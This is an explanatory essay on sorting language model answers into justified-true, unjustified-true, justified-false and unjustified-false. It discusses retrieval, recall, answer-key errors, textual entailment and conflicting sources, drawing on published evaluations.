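# Classifying Language Model Answers by Truth and Justification: The Four-Way Scheme and Its Limits

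## Two questions about an answer and the four categories they give

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, such as an answer to a question. In many products, the model receives more than the question. For example, a customer-service assistant also gets the company's refund policy, and a search assistant gets web pages found by a search engine. A model's supplied information is the text it receives together with the question, including any earlier conversation.

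A person checking the answer can ask whether it is true and whether the supplied information supports it. An answer can be supported but false, as when an assistant repeats an outdated refund policy word for word. An assistant can also give the right refund period when the policy it was given never mentions one, which makes the answer true but unsupported. Together, the two questions give four categories of answer: justified-true, unjustified-true, justified-false and unjustified-false.

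### Supplied information, retrieval and recall

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write this out for a system that receives documents. Call the question x, the documents r and the answer y. The token at position t then comes from the distribution

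p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x, r).

The documents enter this formula only as more text that the probabilities depend on. The formula doesn't force the model to copy from r, and the finished answer doesn't show which words r influenced, so whether the documents support the answer has to be checked separately.

Often a program also chooses the documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, credits to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues, who wanted to make up for knowledge that a model lacks or that has gone out of date. A search program finds the k passages in a collection that best match the question, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model generates its answer from the whole prompt. In the experiments of Fadeeva and colleagues, the collection was the English Wikipedia of 2018,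 and k was 3 for long answers and 5 for short ones. The supplied information doesn't have to be prose. Perez built a system that computes a short list of figures about the streets within walking distance of a point on a map, such as the number of residents and shops, and puts this "spatial brief" in the prompt.

Recall is what a model can do when r is empty. The probabilities then depend only on the question and the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes tests of recall as measuring whether models can retrieve facts "using only information stored in their parameters". A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models it evaluated had encoded over 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and that failures of recall were concentrated on rare facts and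 reversed questions. For example, the reverse of "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" is "Which bridge opened on 19 March 1932?", and a model may answer only one of them correctly.

A model's skill at recall is a poor guide to its skill with supplied text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, measured the two with separate questions. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% when it had to stay within a given document and 30.6% when it had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 did better from memory, scoring 57.1%, than with a document, where it scored 36.2%. Both models are from 2025 and the figures have aged, but I expect the two abilities are still distinct.

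### The two checks

Checking starts with splitting the answer into claims, a claim being the smallest part that can be true or false by itself. Let K be the set of claims in an answer, and suppose that K holds at least one. (A refusal may contain no claim about the subject at all, which leaves nothing to check.)

- The answer is true if every claim in K agrees with the facts, whatever the supplied information contains.
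- The answer is justified if the supplied information supports every claim in K, whatever the facts are.

An answer fails a check if any one of its claims fails it. If a note gives only the bridge's opening year, the answer "It opened in 1932 and is 1,149 metres long" is true but unjustified, because the note doesn't give the length.

A claim can fail either check in two ways, which the four categories do not distinguish. The supplied information may contradict the claim or not mention it, and the claim itself may be false or unverifiable. Fadeeva and colleagues recorded all these outcomes when they labelled claims. They then merged contradicted claims with unmentioned ones, because contradictions made up less than 5% of the data, and dropped the unverifiable claims from their experiments.

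Neither definition mentions how the model arrived at the answer. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) shows why this matters with an example in which a model is given an accurate description of Paris and asked where the Eiffel Tower is. A correct answer may come from the description, from recall or from both, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone. The answer still counts as justified because the description supports it.

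### One bridge, two notes

The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. Imagine two short notes about it, one with the correct year and the other with 1930, a misprint. A user gives a model one of the notes and asks when the bridge opened, and the model answers either "1932" or "1930".

| | The answer is "1932" | The answer is "1930" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The note has 1932 | justified-true | unjustified-false |
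| The note has 1930 | unjustified-true | justified-false |

An answer's truth depends only on the column, while its justification depends on whether the column matches the row. Swapping the notes while keeping the same answer therefore changes whether the answer is justified but not whether it is true.

Suppose half the prompts contain the correct note and half contain the misprint. A model that always copies the note would give justified-true answers when the note is correct and justified-false answers when it is the misprint. A model that ignores the note and always recalls 1932 would also give justified-true answers to half the prompts, but its other answers would be unjustified-true.

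Real models fall somewhere between these two, and where they fall is surprisingly unstable. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) in effect tests the bottom row of the table at scale, with capital cities in place of the bridge. Its prompts state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Given 47,299 such prompts covering 218 countries, 31 models gave the memorized capital 30% of the time on average. The average was 58% for the official languages of countries and only 7% for the founders of companies, in part because the smaller models had no founder's name stored.

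Larger models gave the memorized answer more often, with wide differences between model families, but the wording of the question mattered at least as much. Reframing the question changed Qwen3-14B's rate of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. The same model, given a misprinted note, could therefore produce an unjustified-true answer under one phrasing and a justified-false answer under another. The largest model in the study has 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the strongest current systems.

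Perez also crosses two questions to get four categories, but they are not the same as the four in the table. They are "brief-true", "brief-false", "recall" and "hallucination", and the first question is whether a claim could have come from the brief or brings in something from outside. In an invented example about central Paris, the brief lists 79 restaurants and the passage gives "over 90". That claim is brief-false because it misreads the brief. In the four-way scheme it is unjustified-false, assuming that the brief's count is right. The passage also correctly places the area in the Marais, a district that the brief never names. Perez labels this correct outside knowledge as recall, but in the four-way scheme it would be unjustified-true.

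Justified-false has no counterpart among those labels. Perez checks claims drawn from the brief against the brief, and treats the brief as correct wherever it conflicts with outside knowledge. If the brief gave the wrong number of restaurants, a model that repeated it would get the label brief-true. This is sensible for measuring how well models read, but it can't detect the misprint in the bridge note.

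### What crossing adds to two separate scores

Many evaluations report one score for truth and another for support, but these two scores aren't enough to work out what share of answers falls into each of the four categories.

Let a be the share of answers that are true, g the share that are justified, and j the share that are both. True answers are either justified or unjustified, so the unjustified-true share is a − j. Likewise, the justified-false share is g − j. The four shares add up to 1, so the unjustified-false share is 1 − a − g + j.

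No share can be negative. From a − j ≥ 0 and g − j ≥ 0 it follows that j is at most the smaller of a and g. From 1 − a − g + j ≥ 0 it follows that j is at least a + g − 1, and j can't fall below zero either. Hence

max(0, a + g − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, g).

Suppose that both scores are 80%. The justified-true share can then be anything from 60% to 80%.

| Category | Share | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
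| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| justified-true | j | 60% | 80% |
| unjustified-true | a − j | 20% | 0% |
| justified-false | g − j | 20% | 0% |
| unjustified-false | 1 − a − g + j | 0% | 20% |

These systems would need different repairs. With the smallest overlap, the documents support every false answer, so the obvious repair is to correct the documents. With the largest overlap, the documents support none of the false answers, so looking for misprints would waste time. The fault lies in what the model does with the text or in what the text leaves out. If truth and support were statistically independent, j would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Independence is a poor assumption here, since people supply documents because they expect supported answers to be true more often.

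The gap between the bounds equals the smallest of a, g, 1 − a and 1 − g. It is widest when both scores are 50%, where j can lie anywhere from 0% to 50%. When either score is close to 0% or 100%, the gap is small, and the two separate scores nearly determine j.

The long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues collected from the small model Llama 3B Instruct are such a case. They were assessed claim by claim, but the arithmetic is the same. Of the claims, 91.0% were true and 37.3% were "faithful", meaning justified. The justified-true share must therefore lie between 28.3% and 37.3%, and the unjustified-true share between 53.7% and 62.7%. Even without a joint count, we can tell that more than half of the claims were true but unjustified. This rate doesn't show how the model usually behaves, because the prompt told it to draw equally on the documents and on its own knowledge.

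One more measurement closes the gap altogether. Fadeeva and colleagues split the probability that a claim is true into two parts:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

The first product is j, so an evaluator who knows g needs only the accuracy among the justified answers to calculate j. In the example with two scores of 80%, that accuracy is 75% at the smallest overlap and 100% at the largest.

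These calculations require both scores to cover the same answers, which published scores often don't. The two FACTS benchmarks from Cheng and colleagues use different questions, so a model's document score can't be combined with its memory score in this way. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants that answer questions inside companies, scores correctness and faithfulness separately and notes that a response can have either without the other. But the number and type of responses that count towards its faithfulness score vary between configurations, so applying the bounds to its scores would give an interval that looks exact but is meaningless.

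### Where the words come from

The terms "justified" and "true" come from the traditional philosophical analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On this analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have adequate justification for believing it. Edmund Gettier objected in 1963 that all three conditions can hold by luck. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) matches each condition to a kind of research on language models. Tests of correctness deal with truth, work on explanations and on finding evidence deals with justification, and the paper itself studies belief, which it measures as the model's confidence.

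The four-way scheme leaves out belief, so using it doesn't require deciding whether a language model has any. It also defines justification much more narrowly than usual, since an answer counts as justified only if the supplied information supports it. A person who remembers the year 1932 from a good encyclopedia has a justification for it in the ordinary sense, but a model's recall of the year from training on the same encyclopedia doesn't count as one here.

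Researchers who study language models more often write "faithful" or "grounded" instead of "justified", and "factual" instead of "true". Fadeeva and colleagues cite a 2020 study of automatic summarization by Maynez and colleagues for the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. The distinction suits summarization because a summary can be faithful to its source article even when the article is wrong.

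Šekrst's wording in *Unjustified untrue "beliefs"* is the closest in philosophy, but Šekrst uses "justification" differently. Šekrst compares a model's predictions to beliefs and treats the training data and training process as their justification, so a hallucination is a prediction that the training data do not justify. In the example of the misprinted note, the answer "1932" is unjustified in the four-way scheme because the note has 1930. By the training-data standard, it is presumably justified, since reliable texts about the bridge give 1932. The two classifications are reversed for the answer "1930".

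Šekrst goes on to propose a checking layer built on justification logic, a formal system in which t:F means that t is a justification for F. Some versions of the system include an axiom called factivity, t:F → F, by which whatever has a justification is true. The axiom suits mathematical proofs. Šekrst rejects it for everyday sources, since it would turn any social media post into a truth, and instead ranks sources in five levels from scientific papers and official pages down to unverified websites. The point bears directly on the table. Under factivity the justified-false cell would be empty by definition, and a misprinted note would make it true that the bridge opened in 1930. (At this stage of the argument the justifications are web sources, so the paper's notion of justification has moved closer to supplied information.)

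"Hallucination" is the word most likely to confuse a reader who goes from one paper to another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, explain that before large language models it usually meant output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to a source text. Some researchers still apply it to anything that the retrieved documents don't support. Fadeeva and colleagues argue against this and reserve the word for factual errors. Under both definitions, a justified-true answer is never a hallucination and an unjustified-false answer always is. The definitions disagree on the other two cells of the bridge table. An answer of "1932" from the misprinted note is true but unsupported, so it is a hallucination only if the word means unsupported. An answer of "1930" from the same note is supported but false, so it is a hallucination only if the word means false.

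Zhang and colleagues use the word for both faults, and also for a model that contradicts its own earlier text. Under their definition, the word applies to every category except justified true answers. They also count every unverifiable statement as a conflict with the facts, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

The choice of definition can change a reported rate by a factor of ten. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled claims from Llama 3B Instruct and found that 62.6% were unfaithful to the documents and 5.8% were false.

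## What it takes for an answer to count as true

To report that 5.8% of claims were false, Fadeeva and colleagues needed a standard of truth and a way to apply it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) sets a deliberately strict standard, under which a claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world. This is roughly the standard of a scientific article or Wikipedia. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. One was what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that you may develop arthritis.

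Under the four-way scheme, a claim that holds only within a belief system or tradition, such as "Libras have friendly personalities," counts as false. If a user supplies an astrology page that says this and the model repeats it, the answer is justified-false. A more lenient checker might read the claim as short for "astrologers consider Libras friendly" and call the same answer justified-true.

Lin and colleagues also gave each statement a truth score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that it is true, and applied a cut-off for their main results. The four-way scheme needs a cut-off too. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, one version of GPT-3 answered that it "will shatter into a million pieces", and a checker has to decide whether that exaggeration counts as false.

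### True, correct, truthful and honest

Suppose a model has stored the correct opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and a user asks when it opened. The table compares four possible replies.

| Reply | Are its claims true? | Is it a correct answer? | Is it truthful, as TruthfulQA defines it? | Is it honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It opened in 1932" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "It crosses Sydney Harbour" | yes | no | yes | yes |
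| "I don't know" | it makes none about the bridge | no | yes | no |
| "It opened in 1930" | no | no | no | no |

A correct answer gives the information that the question asked for. A truthful reply, in TruthfulQA's sense, only has to avoid asserting anything false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would be perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness too. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful replies to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its replies were both true and informative. A person with internet access managed 94% and 87%. (Models have improved a great deal since. In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be probably close to human performance on a new version with two options per question.)

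Whether an answer is honest depends on what the model has stored. If it had stored 1930 instead, "It opened in 1930" would be honest but false. Lin and colleagues didn't try to measure honesty, because they saw no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it could give under another prompt. Evans and colleagues make a related distinction between a model's background knowledge and its "truthful orientation". A TruthfulQA score depends on both, so a low score alone doesn't show which one is lacking.

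The four-way scheme uses only the first of these checks, the truth of the claims. It can therefore classify "It crosses Sydney Harbour" as a true answer. An evaluator who cares about relevance has to score it separately.

### Wrong answer keys

The easiest way to check truth is to compare the answer with a key, a list of answers prepared in advance. Suppose the key wrongly gives 1930 as the year the bridge opened, instead of 1932. A model that repeated "1932" from a correct note would be labeled justified-false, and a model that copied "1930" from a misprinted note would be labeled justified-true.

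If a fraction e of the answer key's entries are wrong and the graders make no other mistakes, only answers to those questions can be misclassified, so each category's recorded share is off by at most e. An error of that size hardly matters for a large category, but it can account for all of a small one. For example, if 5% of the key's entries are wrong and an evaluator records 4% of answers as justified-false, all of those answers may actually be true.

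Estimates of e depend heavily on what the auditors checked. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the publications with human-labelled data that it examined reported an error rate, with a median of 6%. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of TruthfulQA's reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspected that the outside researchers were wrong in some of these cases.

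Recent audits report higher rates, mostly because they concentrate on suspicious questions:

- Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. At one stage they dropped 101 of 1,218 questions (8.3%) because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted. They then dropped another 44 because sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the key. They had already filtered the set in favour of questions that leading models got wrong, which probably raised the share of bad keys.
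- *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 medical questions, nearly all of them questions on which leading models disagreed or every model failed. A second reviewer, with instructions to defend the published key, upheld 125 of the auditor's 136 objections. Without those 125 questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 86.83% to 89.87%, so its error rate fell by almost a quarter.
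- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer against the key. The key was wrong in 23.8% of these cases and right in 65.4%, so agreement among models is a reason to recheck a key but a poor reason to overrule it.

The largest corrections were to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Where they changed the question or the final answer, the accuracy of the models they tested rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. Over the whole test, it rose by 7 to 10. Part of this increase may come from the method, since Zhai and colleagues used models' answers both to find suspicious questions and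 as supporting evidence for repairs. But experts made the final decisions, and some of the errors are plain. For example, one answer key confused what an algorithm does in theory with small numerical differences between the routines a graphics chip uses to run it.

Errors also spread from older tests into newer ones built from them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced such errors back to older tests, including the popular mathematics set GSM8K, and found some repeated across many generated variants of one question.

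A correct answer key can still produce wrong labels if answers are compared with it too literally. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of language, formatting or notation. For numerical answers, Haas and colleagues wrote acceptable ranges into the key. For example, any longitude from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct for Lilongwe.

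### Facts that change

An answer key can go out of date. The 2023 test set SelfAware still gives China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) picked out the questions in five popular tests whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers in July 2025, and counted how often the key differed. Multiplying the percentage of questions whose answers can change by the percentage of those with outdated keys gives the outdated share of each whole test.

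| Test | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated keys among those | Outdated keys in the whole test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

These figures are rough. The search program found an accurate answer in about 90% of the cases that people checked, and its mistakes mostly make answer keys look older than they are. The 64% figure for BoolQ is especially hard to believe because its questions take a yes or a no, so nearly two thirds of the changeable answers would have had to reverse.

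BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. When Jiang and colleagues included the passage, the answers of the small model Qwen2.5-7B moved towards the dataset's old answer key and away from the current facts. If an answer agrees with both the passage and the key, the evaluator records it as justified-true. If the facts have since changed, the answer is justified-false, but comparing it with the key can't reveal this because the key is as old as the passage.

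Putting a date in the question solves much of the problem of answers that change over time. For example, the correct answer to "Which country had the most people in 2000?" will always be China. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test, rewords questions with changeable answers so that each refers to a particular time.

### Reference sources and experts

Long answers rarely match an answer key, so evaluators often compare the claims in them with a trusted source. They check for support in the same way, but against a different text. The comparison tests truth only to the extent that the source is correct, complete and current.

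A study of answers about heart disease gives an idea of how often those conditions fail. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used a collection of clinical guidelines as the source, and an automatic checker rejected 606 claims, counting repeats. An audit then sorted the rejections:

| What the audit found | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
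| The claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guidelines and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct by another source, and the guidelines don't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

The last two rows account for 14% of the rejections. In these cases the source failed as a stand-in for truth, so even a perfect checker would not have prevented these rejections.

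Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, make a similar objection to checking research reports against their own citations. A cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so support from one text isn't the same as support from the scientific literature. They recruited PhD-level specialists to judge claims in their own fields, and included hidden test claims whose status was already known. Four out of five of these test claims contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The specialists scored 60.8% on the test claims. If that figure is plain accuracy, they would have scored 80% by marking every claim as unsupported, and they must have missed at least 24% of the planted errors.

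The same specialists did much better when AI agents brought them evidence and they only had to settle disagreements between an agent and the existing label. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. The agents also improved from round to round, so the change of task doesn't explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the evidence, and that labels experts can revisit are more reliable than labels they assign once.

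### Disputed and unverifiable claims

Some questions have no settled answer, and more expertise may not produce one. Among the questions from Humanity's Last Exam that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answers to be wrong, but they left roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain. The reasons for uncertainty included unresolved disagreement between experts and unstated assumptions in the questions.

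A claim may also be impossible to confirm or refute with the evidence at hand. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a study of labelling errors, uses the invented claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression." Its correct label is "false", but an annotator in the example twice chooses "unverifiable". The mistake is understandable because the claim doesn't identify the study.

If a user supplies a blog post containing this sentence and the model repeats it, the answer is justified because the blog post supports it. Whether the answer also counts as true depends on the checker's label and on the evaluator's rule for unverifiable claims.

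| Label | Rule for unverifiable claims | Category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| false | not needed | justified-false |
| unverifiable | count them as false | justified-false |
| unverifiable | leave them out | none |
| unverifiable | accept them unless somebody refutes them | justified-true |

The choice of rule can noticeably change the share of claims counted as true. If 80 of 100 claims are true, 10 are false and 10 are unverifiable, that share is 80% under the first rule, 89% under the second and 90% under the third.

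Fadeeva and colleagues left unverifiable claims out. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) counted unverifiable answers as errors in a test of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, reasoning that every question there should have an answer. That rule is reasonable for such a test, but it would be a bad one for a question about, say, a historical figure's motives, where a claim can be true although no evidence survives. Reporting the unverifiable share separately lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

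### The case for checking consistency instead

Bang and colleagues argue that these difficulties are inherent in the notion of truth. Checking truth requires an "oracle", an authority outside the model that can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. Checking whether an answer is consistent with the input or with the model's training data requires no oracle, because the texts to compare it with are fixed. Bang and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for failures of consistency and want separate tests for truth.

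Their examples concern the location of the latest Summer Olympics as of December 2024. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers "Tokyo". This is false, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data and so isn't a hallucination in their sense. Another model receives a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and answers "Paris". That answer is true but is a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. In the four-way scheme it is unjustified-true.

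As evidence that truth is hard to pin down, Bang and colleagues went through TruthfulQA using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found several kinds of fault:

- Some reference answers are disputable. One denies that there is strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, which published studies dispute.
- Others depend on the date. The reference answer that recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries was wrong for the period when Thailand had decriminalized it.
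- Vague wording decides some cases. Whether any EU country has "big" oil reserves depends on what counts as big.
- Some reference answers are effectively refusals, such as "I have no comment", so a model can lose the point by giving any real answer.

Bang and colleagues also report that more than 200 answers, about a quarter of the test, counted as wrong but could have been factually correct. This figure comes from a multiple-choice version of the test, so it doesn't measure how often the answer key is wrong. In that version, the program adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each option and takes the option with the highest total as the model's choice. An option can win because its tone resembles the model's usual style. When Llama was allowed to answer freely, its answer was that people often attribute "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" to Freud without solid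 evidence, which is compatible with the reference answer that nobody knows who said it. The scoring method was at fault in that case, and a better one would fix the problem without a new theory of truth.

The argument is strongest for supplied information, where the checker has the whole text, and much weaker for training data. Bang and colleagues point out that the relevant passage could be anywhere in the training data, and they treat an answer as consistent if any part of the data supports it. They couldn't search each model's training data, so they assumed that it included Wikipedia and tested the models against that. For short questions, a language model wrote the answer key from Wikipedia pages, and they found that 2.8% of a sample of these keys were wrong. So in practice, their check of consistency with training data also relies on an outside source and an answer key, with the same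 kinds of error.

The best reply is that users need true answers, even when they are hard to check. Someone who asks where the last Olympics took place wants the answer "Paris", and a patient who gets an outdated dose is no safer because the model copied it faithfully. Bang and colleagues don't deny this, since they want tests of truth to continue alongside their own. Their objection gives evaluators good reason to publish error rates for their answer keys, date their questions and set unresolved ones aside, but not to stop checking truth, because most questions have answers that people can establish. Even in Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues certified 1,811 of the 2,500 questions and failed to settle the other 689.

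## What it takes for an answer to count as justified

The second check compares an answer with a text instead of with the facts. The evaluator first has to decide which text to use and how closely a claim must follow from it, which makes the check harder than it looks.

### Supports, contradicts, leaves open

A text supports a claim if a reader who accepted the text could reasonably conclude that the claim is true. It contradicts the claim if the reader could reasonably conclude that it is false, and it leaves the claim open if the reader could conclude neither. For example, the text "The bridge opened in 1932" supports "The bridge opened in the 1930s", contradicts "The bridge opened in 1950", and leaves open "The bridge is 1,149 metres long".

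The four-way scheme labels an answer "unjustified" whether the source contradicts it or simply doesn't address it. Automatic checkers often do the same. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), a system for checking claims against sources, the claim mentions 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source has 500 from 8. The system labels the claim "Not Attributable" because its two labels can't distinguish a contradiction from a missing figure. The difference appears only in the longer output, which advises changing 12 to 8.

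A single "unjustified" label covers both claims that a document contradicts and claims that it leaves open, but the difference matters for two reasons. First, a contradicted claim can often be corrected from the document, while a claim left open needs support from another document or has to be removed. Second, a true claim shows that a document is wrong somewhere only if the document contradicts it. An evaluator looking for misprints would therefore want to check the true answers that the documents contradict, but the single label mixes these with harmless additions.

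A long sentence can be partly supported and partly contradicted. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), annotators check summaries against their sources and judge support and refutation separately. A sentence counts as supported if at least some of its information matches the source, so it can get both labels. Splitting answers into single claims removes most such cases.

### How much a reader may add

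The definition of support above is close to what language processing researchers call textual entailment. According to *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues), a text entails a claim if a person reading the text would typically infer that the claim is most likely true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives annotators a handier test, which is to put "According to the source" in front of the claim and ask whether the result is accurate.

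In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues define entailment by what a typical reader would be justified in inferring from a text. They show that strict implication, the logical relation that holds when a text can't be true while the claim is false, is too strict for ordinary reading. "There are Algerians in Paris" doesn't strictly imply "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could become part of another country, yet any reader would draw the conclusion.

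Readers therefore have to add some knowledge of their own. Bentivogli and colleagues limit it with a rule: the text and the background knowledge together must yield the claim, but the knowledge alone must not. With E for the text, B for the background knowledge and c for the claim, this is

E and B together imply c, but B alone does not.

If the rule is taken literally, a note with the year 1932 doesn't support "1932" whenever the reader already knew the year. The rule works better if B contains only what the reader needs to get from the text to the claim, so B would be empty in this case.

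| Text | Claim | What the reader must add | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "There are Algerians in Paris" | There are Algerians in France | Paris is in France | yes |
| Running times of three films: 178, 179 and 201 minutes | The *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes | addition, and that these films are the trilogy | yes, for most readers |
| "The bridge opened in the year Franklin Roosevelt was first elected president" | The bridge opened in 1932 | the date of the election | depends on the reader |
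| A refund policy | 7 is a prime number | the whole claim | no |
| None | The bridge opened in 1932 | the whole claim | no |

Rashkin and colleagues give the film example to show how much a simple sum can require. Besides the addition and the list of films, the reader has to assume that every figure refers to the version shown in cinemas. They had five annotators judge each answer, partly because background knowledge varies from person to person.

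Some evaluators allow much less inference. A prompt in *AttributionBench* (2024) instructs evaluators to look for direct and explicit support and to avoid inferring too much. Another, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), forbids using external information to check whether a sentence implies a claim. If the claim calls John a politician and the sentence doesn't, the claim fails, even if John is a well-known politician. Even the example of the Algerians in France would fail under that rule. A strict rule makes labels more consistent, but it also marks down answers that users would accept.

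The opposite danger is that an irrelevant text counts as support. A mathematical truth such as "7 is a prime number" can't be false, so every text strictly implies it, including a refund policy. The rule of Bentivogli and colleagues blocks this result because the claim doesn't depend on the text, but the answer is then labeled unjustified-true. That label sounds like a criticism, although nothing is wrong with the answer. Evaluators can avoid the problem by leaving such claims out of the support check.

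Difficult theorems are harder to classify. Suppose the supplied information is a set of axioms and the answer is a theorem whose proof was a major achievement. The axioms imply the theorem, but Korman and colleagues deny that they textually entail it, since no ordinary reader would draw the inference. An answer that only states the theorem should therefore count as unjustified. An answer that includes the proof has a better case for being justified, because the reader can follow it from the axioms step by step.

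Facts in the user's message count as supplied information, even when they arrive with the question and there is no separate document. If someone writes that they had three tickets, bought four more and want to know how many they have, the message supports "seven". When neither a document nor the message supplies relevant facts, nothing can support the answer, and the scheme only separates true answers from false ones.

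### Two documents that disagree

Adding text can also take support away. In an example from Korman and colleagues, "Most of the passengers survived" supports "Some of the passengers died" because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. Adding a second report that everyone survived removes that support.

A model might receive both notes about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the correct one with 1932 and the misprint with 1930. If one supporting passage is enough to justify an answer, either year passes the support check, so "1932" is justified-true and "1930" is justified-false.

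The problem is worse in classical logic, because a contradiction implies every claim. Priest, Tanaka and Weber (2026) call such a logic "explosive" in *Paraconsistent Logic*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. For example, the misprint implies that the bridge either opened in 1930 or crosses the Thames. The correct note rules out 1930, so the bridge crosses the Thames. Paraconsistent logics are designed to block such derivations. They are needed in practice because, according to the entry, computers commonly hold inconsistent information as a result of data-entry mistakes or the use of several sources.

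Human readers don't draw conclusions about the Thames from the two notes, so a definition based on readers avoids the explosion, but it still needs a rule for the two years. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) object in *ConflictScore* that existing measures treat all the documents as one source and may count a claim as supported if any document supports it. They label each claim against each document and count the claims that are both supported and contradicted. In their worked example, all six claims have at least one supporting document, but four also have a document against them. The share of supported claims is 100% if one supporting document is enough and 33% if a contradiction cancels support.

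Such conflicts can affect much of an answer. Liu and colleagues gave models 100 contentious questions with search results on both sides. About 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers were in conflict, and telling the model to be balanced lowered that share by only about one percentage point. The verdict on those claims therefore depended on the evaluator's rule for such conflicts.

They also measure how one-sided a conflict is. If D⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it, the ratio is

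D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻).

With one note for each year, the ratio is 0.5 for both answers. With nine correct notes and one misprint, it is 0.1 for "1932" and 0.9 for "1930". The ratio is informative as long as the documents are independent, but if nine of ten websites copied the same misprint, the wrong year would have a ratio of 0.1.

Search results can appear to disagree without contradicting each other. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts classify the search results for 458 queries and set out what a good answer should do in each case.

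| What the search results contain | Queries | What the answer should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 161 | answer directly |
| Different answers that are compatible | 115 | combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | prefer the recent source |
| Misinformation | 5 | disregard the inaccurate source |

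Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city, so a page that favours buses and a page that favours cars can both be right. Cattan and colleagues took most of their queries from collections prone to conflict, so their counts don't show how common each case is in ordinary searches.

The last row is a problem for the four-way scheme because an evaluator has to know which source is inaccurate to disregard it. If the evaluator finds out by checking the facts, the test for support now includes a test for truth, and justified-false answers start to disappear by definition. A date printed on a document doesn't create this problem, because it is part of the supplied information and a reader can use it to settle the conflict.

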